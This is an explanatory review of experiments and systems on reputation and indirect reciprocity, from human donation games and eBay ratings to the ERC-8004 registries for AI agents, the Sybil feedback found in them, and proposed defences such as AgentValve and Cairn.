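People enter an experiment already knowing why reputation matters, because they have spent their lives judging others and being judged. But it is hard to tell whether someone cooperates to protect future income or simply because they dislike looking mean. The most useful experiments keep the game's payoffs the same and change either what others can learn about a player or whether they can still respond to what they learn.

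### Helping those who have helped others

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, had 79 Swiss students play a donation game in eight groups. Over six rounds, each student had six turns as donor and six as recipient. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that the person they helped could never repay them directly. Each donor saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions.

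*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that in seven of eight groups, recipients who got money had higher image scores on average than those who were refused. Students who rarely gave anything helped only recipients with very high scores.

*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) describes a close replication with 60 people in London. Giving cost 50p and brought the recipient £2, and donors saw the recipient's last five decisions. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 above their group's average for that round, while those who got nothing had scores 0.46 below it. This reproduced the original study's main result, but stingy donors were no choosier than generous ones, unlike in the original.

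The researchers also analysed the decisions one by one, but this supported the main result only when they left out the first round and the 11 people who always gave or always refused. Reputation made no visible difference to those 11, so leaving them out overstates how much it affects a typical donor. Nine earlier studies with similar designs had all found the basic effect, though five shared authors with the original study.

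In the London game, people who gave more earned less, partly because the computer assigned roles at random and those who were donors more often were recipients less often. The researchers think the game's short length, only twelve rounds, also contributed.

A rough calculation from their second analysis supports them. Giving instead of refusing made each later donor about 7 percentage points more likely to help. With £2 at stake, that is worth 14p per turn as recipient, so a donor needed four later turns to recover the 50p but had fewer than three left on average.

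Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) found in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* that generosity paid off only if players could punish unhelpful strangers. This fits the basic condition, in which punishment adds to what an agent loses through a bad reputation.

### How people judge a justified refusal

In theory, image scoring undermines itself because it penalises donors for refusing bad partners. Milinski and his colleagues tested whether people consider the reason for a refusal. They secretly instructed one player in each group never to help anyone, then observed how others treated the donors who refused that player. Under a standing rule those refusals are justified, so the donors should have kept their good reputation.

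When donors turned down an unhelpful player, other players penalised them almost as often as image scoring predicts. The donors seemed to expect this penalty, because they compensated by refusing others less often.

Milinski suggests that people use the cruder rule because it still works when information is missing. Under a standing rule, one gap in the record can make it impossible to tell whether a refusal was justified, but a few unseen acts hardly matter if someone has a score of +15. However, *Cooperation through Image Scoring* cites 2005 work by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels as evidence that people do use a standing rule.

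### Tying a public good to a reputation

People also face dilemmas where they can't exclude a free rider. In an experiment published in 2002, Milinski and two colleagues tested whether a reputation earned in such a game would carry over to another game. HealthDay's *Study Reinforces Power of the Golden Rule* (2002) describes the design, which put 114 students in 19 groups of six.

In the public goods rounds, each student could put 2.50 German marks into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the six. A contributor got back 0.83 marks from her own contribution, a net loss of 1.67 marks. In the helping rounds, a donor could give up 2.50 marks so that another player received 4 marks. Before deciding, the donor saw what that player had done in both games.

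Refusing to contribute saved a player 1.67 marks but risked losing later gifts of 4 marks. If only the next donor had responded, refusing would have been profitable unless it made that donor at least 42 percentage points more likely to refuse in turn. But the record stayed visible, so smaller responses from several donors could also make refusing unprofitable.

Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds. They kept contributing at a rate that Milinski described to HealthDay as "almost 90 percent." The other nine groups played eight public goods rounds before any helping rounds, and their contributions fell steadily.

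All the groups then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions collapsed in those groups but held up in the rest. The game was the same for everyone, so the difference came from what players expected to happen later.

Players in an earlier experiment had contributed at a similar level, about 90%, when they could punish free riders. In a typical version, as Milinski describes it, a player pays €1 to take €3 from someone else, and the cost of the punishment usually cancels out the gain from higher contributions. A donor who refuses to help a free rider in a helping round saves money instead, although the pair loses the 1.50 marks the gift would have added.

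Switching between two games might have raised contributions for some reason other than reputation, such as confusion. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, checked this by giving each of 120 students two pseudonyms. Donors in the helping game could see what a player had done under one name (the linked name) but not the other. In the ten groups that used the linked name first in the main part of the experiment, players contributed 63% of the time under that name and 44% under the unlinked one. In the ten groups that used the unlinked name first, they contributed 66% of the time under the linked name and 48% under the unlinked one.

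Knowing that donors would see the record raised contributions by 18 or 19 percentage points. But people still contributed nearly half the time when doing so couldn't help them in the other game, and even the experimenters couldn't trace a pseudonym to a person. Some may have wanted to be fair, and others may have hoped to keep the rest of the group contributing, since the same six people stayed together.

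Gifts to outsiders can also improve a reputation. In another experiment by Milinski's group, players could give to UNICEF between helping rounds. The experimenters secretly told one player in each group either always to give or never to give. Those who always gave received 12.80 marks more from the other players on average, but their donations cost them 40 marks, so they would have earned more by keeping the money. They also got more votes, eight to three, in a surprise election for a student representative.

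### Partners, strangers and feedback

*Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2001) compared people who could reward their own benefactor with people who could reward only somebody else's benefactor. The first gifts were only slightly smaller in the indirect version. This shows that people will give even when only a third party can reward them, but it isn't strong evidence about reputation, because people can pass on a kindness without knowing the next person's record.

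*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) tested the effect of records of sellers' past behavior by comparing three markets. In each, buyers decided whether to send money, and sellers then decided whether to ship the goods or just keep the money. In the first market, people traded with a series of strangers and knew nothing about them. In the second, they also traded with strangers, but buyers could see how each seller had treated earlier buyers. In the third, the same buyer and seller traded with each other every time.

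Feedback led to much more successful trade among strangers, but still less than between fixed partners. Bolton and colleagues explain the remaining gap as a public goods problem. A buyer who takes a chance on an unproven seller bears the whole risk, while everyone who later reads the feedback benefits from what the buyer learned. With a fixed partner, the buyer keeps that benefit.

Repetition also produced more cooperation than reputation did among the language models Tewolde and colleagues tested. But those models often didn't treat a good record as a sign that a partner would cooperate, whereas people in the helping games rewarded good records.

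### Names on a sign-up sheet

Laboratory games involve small groups and rules that the experimenters explain. *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (Yoeli, Rand and colleagues, 2014) instead studied cooperation in 15 housing communities in California, where the residents didn't know they were in an experiment.

The electricity company PG&E wanted households to let it install a switch that could turn down their air conditioning when demand was unusually high. This helps prevent blackouts for everyone, but a household that joins may have to put up with a warm afternoon. Residents received a letter about the programme and could join by filling in a sheet posted in a shared space, usually next to the mailboxes.

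Some sign-up sheets asked for a name and flat number, which neighbours could read, while others asked only for a code that hid the resident's identity. The researchers also varied whether the letter offered $25 for joining and whether it described the programme as a public good. The table shows the share of residents who joined.

| Residents | Anonymous sheet | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| All who read that the programme was a public good | 3.0% | 8.8% |
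| – in apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| – in houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| – owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| – renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| A separate group whose letter left this out | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Visible names nearly tripled participation among the 1,408 residents in the top row, although more than nine in ten still didn't join. The $25 offer raised participation by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that visibility had nearly seven times the effect of the money. They calculate that PG&E would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of visibility, if each extra dollar had the same effect.

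The calculation depends heavily on that last assumption. A payment of $25 attracts only households that would put up with the inconvenience for $25 or less, so the company learns little about how many would accept $75. If most households wanted about $60, an offer of $75 could work far better than calculated.

The estimate of the matching payment is also unstable because it involves dividing by such a small effect. If $25 raised participation by 1.5 points, the matching payment would be about $104, but if the increase was 0.5 points, it would be about $313. In the abstract of the journal version, Yoeli and colleagues report that visibility had "over four times" the effect of the money, which would put the matching payment at just over $100. The experiment shows that visible names raised participation more than $25 did, but not that they would raise it more than a much larger payment.

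The cash offer was also expensive for what it achieved. If 30 households in 1,000 would join anyway and the offer brings in nine more, the company pays all 39 of them $25 each. That totals $975, or about $108 for each extra household. Asking for a name instead of a code adds almost nothing to the cost.

Yoeli and colleagues argue that people joined to protect their reputations, because visibility worked best in apartment buildings and among owners, where neighbours were likely to matter most. People in apartment buildings meet in shared spaces, and the sheets there were usually easier to see, so q in the basic condition is higher. Owners expect to stay longer than renters, so their δ is higher.

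This is reasonable evidence, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to own or rent. Adding controls such as ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use made the differences stronger, but owners and renters may differ in ways nobody measured.

The comparison between the two letters is weaker. When names were visible, participation was almost the same with either letter. The effect of visibility differed between the letters mainly because twice as many people joined on the anonymous sheets if the letter didn't mention a public good. This difference in effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The tripling therefore depends partly on how few people signed up anonymously when the letter appealed to the common good.

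### When payment weakens the image motive

Even if visibility and money each encourage people to join, combining them may not work best when people act partly to show what kind of person they are.

Suppose 30 of 100 residents are public-spirited and would join without pay. Anyone who sees a name on the sign-up sheet can conclude that the person is public-spirited. A $25 payment then brings in another 30 residents who only want the money, so each name is now equally likely to belong to either kind of person. For someone who valued being thought public-spirited at $60, signing is now worth about $30 in esteem plus the $25 payment, a total of about $55, which makes joining less attractive than before.

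In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) asked people to do a dull task that raised money for charity. Some worked in private, and some knew that others would learn how much they had done. Paying people raised the effort of those who worked in private but had little or no effect on the rest.

A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

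Parents may have come late more often after the fine because it turned extra time into something they could buy, so they no longer felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting. They may also have learned that nothing worse than a small charge would happen to them. This second explanation doesn't require guilt, since an agent that had feared losing its place would also have reason to come late more often once it found that the penalty was small.

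Payment weakens a reputation when observers care why the agent helped. It doesn't in the donation-game models, where an agent earns a good label by helping, whether or not somebody also paid for the help. A designer who records only acts can therefore combine payment and reputation more safely, as long as the people who read the record don't start asking about motives.

### How much being watched matters

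Visibility can have a smaller effect than it did on the Californian sign-up sheets. In a 2018 meta-analysis called *Does observability affect prosociality?*, Bradley and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that people cooperate more when others can observe them, but that the average effect is small. The effect was larger when real observers were present than when people merely felt watched, and larger in repeated decisions than in single ones.

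Both differences are to be expected if people are thinking partly about future dealings. But a cue that can't affect anyone's payoff, such as a picture of eyes on the wall, should have no effect on someone who is only protecting future income, so where such cues work, they work through habit or feeling.

Children take years to develop a strategic concern for reputation. *The psychological foundations of reputation-based cooperation* (Manrique, Zeidler and colleagues, 2021) reports that children under two already help others but don't seem to do it for show. From about five, they share more and steal less when another child is watching. Chimpanzees in the same experiment behaved no differently when watched.

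Manrique and colleagues suggest that managing a reputation requires the ability to see oneself as others do and the ability to give up something now for a later reward. The second ability corresponds to a learner's discount factor γ. People are more generous when told to focus on the future, and some language models were also more generous when their prompt gave later rounds more weight.

The effect of visibility also depends on what observers do with the information. Yoeli and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which American students contributed much more to a public good when others could respond to their record in a pairwise game. When researchers repeated the experiment with students in Romania, visibility had no such benefit, because the Romanian players didn't penalise those who had failed to contribute. The payoffs and records were the same, so the same reputation system can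 work in one population and fail in another.

### Agents that don't care about their image

An agent with no feelings about its image would still have reason to cooperate in several of these experiments. If enough donors responded to its record, it would contribute to the public good while there were helping rounds to come, and stop when the experimenters announced that there would be no more. It would also contribute under the linked name, and trade more honestly when it had a fixed partner or when buyers could read feedback.

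It would not give to UNICEF for a return of a third of the money, or respond to a picture of eyes. It would also never refuse to do something merely because a payment made its motives look worse, unless that changed how others later treated it. The Californian experiment is harder to classify, because owners can expect to meet their neighbours again but perhaps risked only some embarrassment by not signing. McKee and colleagues' human groups, which did more of the shared work when players could recognise one another, are also harder to classify.

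A reputation system also depends on how people respond to the record. Even a selfish donor will refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. But helping someone with a good reputation costs money, and many people in these experiments did it in games too short for them to earn the money back. A self-interested agent that deals with such people can profit from a good reputation because they reward it at their own expense. If every agent were self-interested, donors would help only when the benefit to their own reputation repaid the cost, and there would probably have been very little giving in short games like the one in London.

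## Reputation systems in use

Buyers in an online marketplace serve their own interest by choosing the seller with the better record, whereas donors in the donation games have to give up money to reward a good record. These marketplace systems tend to be weakest in how the record is made, such as who may add to it and whether they have reason to be honest.

### What a record is worth on eBay

Well-rated sellers on eBay may earn more because of their ratings, or because they also write better descriptions and pack more carefully. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, separated the two by working with one established dealer, who sold matched lots of vintage postcards under both his usual name and a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

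If a seller could save half the price by sending worthless goods but would lose his established name, he would give up 8.1% on every later sale. Honesty would therefore earn him more if he expected at least seven more sales. A seller who whitewashes, or starts again under a new name, also gives up this premium until the new name has its own history.

But a single complaint doesn't destroy an established seller's reputation. In a second experiment, the researchers compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. If buyers are equally forgiving of established sellers, one fraud costs the seller much less than this calculation assumes. Both results come from one dealer in cheap goods, and buyers may read a seller's ratings more carefully before spending thousands.

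### Retaliation and inflated ratings

eBay originally let both sides rate each other. A buyer who complained risked a negative rating in return, so some dissatisfied buyers kept quiet and later buyers never learned of the problem. Direct reciprocity between two traders was spoiling the information that indirect reciprocity needs.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, tested two fixes for rating systems in laboratory markets. One hid each side's rating until both had submitted theirs or could no longer do so. The other added a rating that only buyers could give. Both made the records more accurate, and trust and the efficiency of trade increased. eBay introduced such one-sided ratings in 2007, showing sellers only averages so that they couldn't tell which buyers had rated them poorly. In 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

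Buyers may also withhold criticism because they don't want to harm the seller. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that ratings in an online labour market rose over time by more than better work could explain. How much a rating harms a worker depends on the ratings others get. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating can keep a worker from being hired, so a mildly disappointed employer gives five as well and the average rises further.

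The marketplace then asked employers for private ratings, which were more candid. When it started publishing averages of the private ratings, those ratings began to rise too. The more a rating affects someone's future, the more reluctant people are to give a bad one, so a large reputational incentive can make the ratings less reliable.

### A shared record or an immediate exchange

File-sharing networks face a social dilemma because every user wants to download but would rather not use bandwidth for uploading. They also have to keep out users who send corrupt files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a reputation record shared across the whole network.

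Each user subtracts bad downloads from good ones for every other user, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. A user's overall score then depends on who trusts that user:

score of j = (1 − a) × sum over all i of (score of i × i's trust in j) + a × pⱼ

The network repeats this calculation until the scores settle. The last term gives a fixed share of trust to a few users who are trusted from the start, such as the network's founders.

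That term limits what a group of liars can gain by praising each other. Suppose two of five users trust only each other, and nobody else trusts them. If everyone starts with a score of 0.2 and a = 0, the pair keeps 40% of all trust. With a = 0.2 and the fixed share going to an honest founder, the pair's total shrinks by a fifth at each step and approaches zero. But if honest users mistakenly give the pair 5% of their trust, its total settles at about 17%. Adding fake users to the group doesn't change this total, because it depends only on the trust that comes from outside.

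BitTorrent works without a shared record of users' behavior. As Cohen (2003) describes in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, the program splits a file into pieces, and users who are missing different pieces trade them. Every ten seconds, each user's program checks which partners are sending it data fastest and uploads to those, usually four at a time. It also uploads to one partner regardless of how fast that partner sends data, and changes that partner every 30 seconds, which lets newcomers start trading.

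This is direct reciprocity with very short rounds. A user who refuses to upload loses most downloads within seconds, and returning under a new name brings only another free trial. The method works because both partners want parts of the same file at the same time. A user who has the whole file gains nothing by continuing to upload, and a program that hires another to translate one document may never deal with it again. For one-off purchases like that, a buyer needs to know how the seller treated others.

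### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording this information about AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and later on other networks. It defines three registries:

- **Identity:** Each agent gets a numbered token that points to a file describing its services. The owner can edit the file, and can sell or give away the token.
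- **Reputation:** Clients post a number about an agent, with optional labels and a link to further evidence.
- **Validation:** Independent checkers record whether work was done properly, for example by repeating it with their own money at stake.

The rules on who may give feedback changed as the *ERC-8004* standard developed. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to rate it when it accepted a task, and the ratings stayed off the blockchain. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) put scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the agent's signed permission. The live contracts let anyone rate an agent without permission, except its registered owner and operators, and the score can be almost any number.

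If reviewers need an agent's permission to leave feedback, the agent can exclude likely critics, but without that requirement, people who have never dealt with the agent can review it. Neither rule stops Sybil attacks, since an owner can authorise its own fake clients. The later draft acknowledges this and leaves the solution to others, predicting that separate services would emerge to judge reviewers and combine their feedback into scores.

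### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three networks up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
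| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. Over half of those on Ethereum had no link to a file. Even the 3–15% in the table may overstate the share of working agents because, although the study's abstract describes their services as live, the classification checks only whether a valid file lists a service.

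Registering placeholders isn't necessarily dishonest. One platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. It is harder to explain why reviewers rated so many placeholders. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file, so clients could not learn from the registry what those agents did.

The feedback also mixes different kinds of numbers. Some reviewers rated agents out of 100, some rated them out of 5, and others recorded yes or no, or revenue in dollars. An agent with one rating of 90 and one revenue report of $1,600 has an average "score" of 845. Filtering by label helps only partly, because reviewers used different scales under the same label.

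On each network, between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records cited neither a payment nor a task as evidence of a transaction. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind used by x402, a system through which agents pay for services online.

### Flagging reviewers by who funded them

A new wallet must receive some of the network's currency before it can post feedback. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the first account that sent it money, and flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a source. They also linked wallets across networks.

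Some of the feedback is unlikely to have come from independent clients. One account on BNB Smart Chain had funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 records about only 312 agents, and 73% of those records gave the same score of 70.

A shared source of money doesn't prove shared control. Strangers can have the same first funder because they withdrew money from the same exchange or use a platform that pays their initial fees. This matters when interpreting the 770 records on Base that cite a payment. The method flags 92.6% of them, the same share as for records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers can enter anything in the payment field.

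Yet 669 of the 770 records carry a payment code that matches a real transaction, and roughly 600 or more of those 669 must be flagged. The reviewers may have copied the codes or paid agents they controlled. But the same platform handled all except one of the payments, so some reviewers may have been genuine customers whose wallets it had funded.

The method can also miss Sybils, because it leaves out wallets first funded by a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. An operator who knows the method could also evade it by funding each wallet from a different source. The flagged shares are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low.

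Coordinated feedback doesn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had other feedback, the records flagged as coordinated raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An automated rating service with many wallets would also be flagged, even if it was not meant to promote any agent.

### The price of a better score

The manipulation costs in the table don't depend on the method for finding Sybils. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of extra ratings of 100 that it needs to reach an average of τ is

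n(τ − m) / (100 − τ),

rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. On Base, these cost about one cent in total. The median agent needs only one.

Without a limit on rating values, a single rating can change an agent's average by any amount. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. A median would resist this, since an attacker has to supply about half of all ratings to control it. But flagged reviewers already supply more than 90% of the feedback on two of the three networks, so a median wouldn't help there if most of those reviewers are Sybils.

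These prices apply to an average over all reviewers. Under the standard, users should avoid that average and name the reviewers they trust, which would make an attack harder. But a client that doesn't know any reviewers has no good way to choose them, and the services meant to help with this had not emerged.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of changing an agent's score with what agents earn. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times that cost. This ratio is not the return on an attack, because the attacker gains only the part of future earnings that a better score would bring, which nobody has measured.

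### Tying feedback to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry accept only reviews that refer to a payment or task it can verify. They haven't built or tested this requirement. It would exclude most of the existing feedback and stop people from rating agents they have never hired.

Owners could still hire themselves. If Ana controls both the buyer and the seller, a $10 payment comes back to her, and she loses only the fees. With a 5% platform fee, 100 fake sales at $10 cost her $50. Weighting reviews by the amount paid makes this more expensive but also gives large customers more influence. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their review, which would require a way to settle disputes.

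### Limiting the money at risk

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) accept that Sybils will exist and limit how much they can take. Their system replaces the single public score with the amounts of money that each agent is willing to entrust to another. Before Ana can pay a seller she doesn't know, the system must find a chain of trust from her to the seller that has enough unused capacity.

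For example, if Ana trusts Ben with $10 and Ben trusts the seller with $10, Ana can pay the seller up to $10. The system reserves that capacity until she gives feedback. If she is satisfied, it frees the capacity and increases her direct trust in the seller by the amount of the payment. If she isn't, the reserved capacity disappears.

Every chain of trust from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller includes a link where an honest agent trusts a dishonest one. If the trust on all these links adds up to $20, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. Sybils can't raise this limit by trusting each other with millions, just as members of a group can't raise the group's total in EigenTrust by praising each other. Unlike reputation alone, the limit also protects buyers when the stakes are unusually high.

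New sellers start by buying trust from a few agents that the system assumes are honest. They pay a non-refundable fee equal to the trust they receive, so a fraudster who buys $20 of trust can use it to put at most $20 at risk at a time.

Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 Sybils to a network and found that the amount at risk stayed at the limit. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two simple rules that added up positive feedback. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

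The protection also blocks many legitimate payments when few agents trust each other. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. Even with the loosest settings they tested, only half went through. For 44 of the payments, the network didn't contain enough trust by any route. In artificial networks where each agent trusted six others, almost all payments went through, so fewer should fail if agents in the market come to trust more of the others.

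The limit also caps only the amount at risk at any one time, so total losses can exceed it. If Ana doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the seller can use that part of the limit again. A seller with a $20 limit could then take $20 from one buyer after another. Positive feedback also raises the limit, so a patient fraudster can earn trust honestly and then exploit it.

Dishonest buyers can do damage too, by complaining about good service, which destroys trust between the honest agents along the chain. Zhang and colleagues prove that this damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the dishonest buyers have paid to honest agents. With chains of up to eight steps, the multiple is seven, and the average in tests on the Ethereum network was 3.6. Buyers can also delay their feedback to tie up capacity that others need.

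### Ratings that fade

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service separate from ERC-8004 that rates agents, tools and data sources. Cairn gives recent ratings more weight because services can get worse without warning. It also treats having no ratings as different from having an average record.

Cairn keeps two totals for each agent, G for good evidence and B for bad, which both start at 1. A rating s between 0 and 1 adds s to G and 1 − s to B, and less if the rater only inspected the service. Whatever either total has gained above 1 halves every three days. With n = G + B − 2 as the amount of evidence, the score is

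κ × G/(G + B) + (1 − κ) × ½, where κ = n/(n + 3).

An unrated agent scores 0.5, and a single rating of 0 lowers this only to 0.46. Ten perfect ratings at once raise it to 0.82, but twelve days without new ratings lower it to 0.52.

Bad records fade equally fast. An agent with ten ratings of 0 can recover from 0.18 to 0.48 in twelve days by doing nothing, so it may not need a new name to escape a bad record. The formula also favours busy agents. A flawless agent that gets one rating a day never scores much above 0.72, while an equally good one that gets ten a day reaches 0.95.

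Chard and colleagues tested the method in simulations where some agents gave wrong answers or false ratings. Scores were close to agents' true success rates as long as most raters were honest. When close to half the raters were dishonest, nearly all honest agents scored poorly. Cairn therefore needs another defence against Sybils (fake identities), because anyone who can easily create identities can create a majority of raters.

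In the simulations, agents identified liars almost perfectly when they chose partners at random or merely favoured those with higher scores. When they refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score, detection nearly collapsed because nobody collected new evidence about the agents they avoided. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels described this public goods problem in their laboratory market.

Cairn reduces the effort of rating by having a small language model judge each interaction. Chard and colleagues compared such judgements with popularity by having a model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the votes the agents had received. A second model largely agreed with the first, which suggests that the judgements are consistent but doesn't show that they predict how an agent will behave when hired.

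### When the agent behind the name changes

An agent's record helps buyers predict its behaviour only if whatever produced its past behaviour is still in place. For a person, this is usually a reasonable assumption. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, and its owner can replace all of these overnight. Under ERC-8004, the agent's identity and feedback stay the same after such a change. In a forum discussion of ERC-8004, one developer objected that a rated agent might not give the same results after somebody bought it.

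The record may still give the owner an incentive to test a new model before installing it, because a worse model will lose customers once the ratings fall. After a sale, by contrast, the software may stay the same while the new owner has different plans, such as sacrificing a good reputation to commit a few large frauds.

How quickly an agent's score reflects a change in its work depends on how the system combines ratings. Suppose an agent with 300 perfect ratings switches to a model that fails every time, and it gets ten new ratings a day. A plain average would take 30 days to fall to 0.5. Cairn's score would take three days, during which about 30 customers would still receive bad work. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that began honestly and then switched to wrong answers were caught in 95% of cases within the period simulated.

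Starting a new record after every update would avoid misleading buyers, but agents that improve often would always face the disadvantages of newcomers. Showing the agent's version next to each rating would be a compromise. ERC-8004 lets owners record a version number, but the registry doesn't verify it. Trusted hardware that can prove which program ran would help, and the validation registry is meant to support such proofs.

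If Ana's owner runs 100 copies of Ana under separate names, buyers can learn something about all of them from one copy's failure only if they know the copies are the same. Separate names can also weaken the owner's incentive to behave well. For example, if one party secretly owns seven of the ten sellers in a market, a buyer who avoids one of the seven and chooses at random among the rest has a two-in-three chance of choosing the same owner again.

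In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, an independent agent loses 2.16 from a bad reputation. If the agent's owner recovers two thirds of the lost business through copies under other names, the owner loses only 0.72, which is less than the 1 saved by cheating. Giving all copies one shared record would restore the incentive not to cheat, provided that the registry could identify their owner.

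### What market data can't show about cause

On Ethereum, 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a listed service had feedback from flagged reviewers, compared with 9% of those without a link to a file. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers choose the agents clients are most likely to hire. But working agents also attract more real customers, and a platform may test its own agents from wallets it has funded. Either could produce the same pattern, because the data show who funded a reviewer but not why the reviewer posted.

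The data also can't show whether the scores influence anyone. If highly rated agents earned more, it might be because clients trusted the scores or because better agents get both higher scores and more work. Xiong and colleagues leave the effect of manipulation on clients' choices and losses to future research.

An experiment could settle whether scores affect hiring by showing them to a randomly chosen half of clients and comparing whom the two groups hire. To find out whether reputation makes agents behave better, researchers would have to vary whether the agents' owners expect future clients to see their ratings, then measure the quality of the work. Resnick and colleagues' postcard sales show that buyers pay more for an established name, but the same dealer filled every order, so they can't show whether sellers become more honest to earn that premium.
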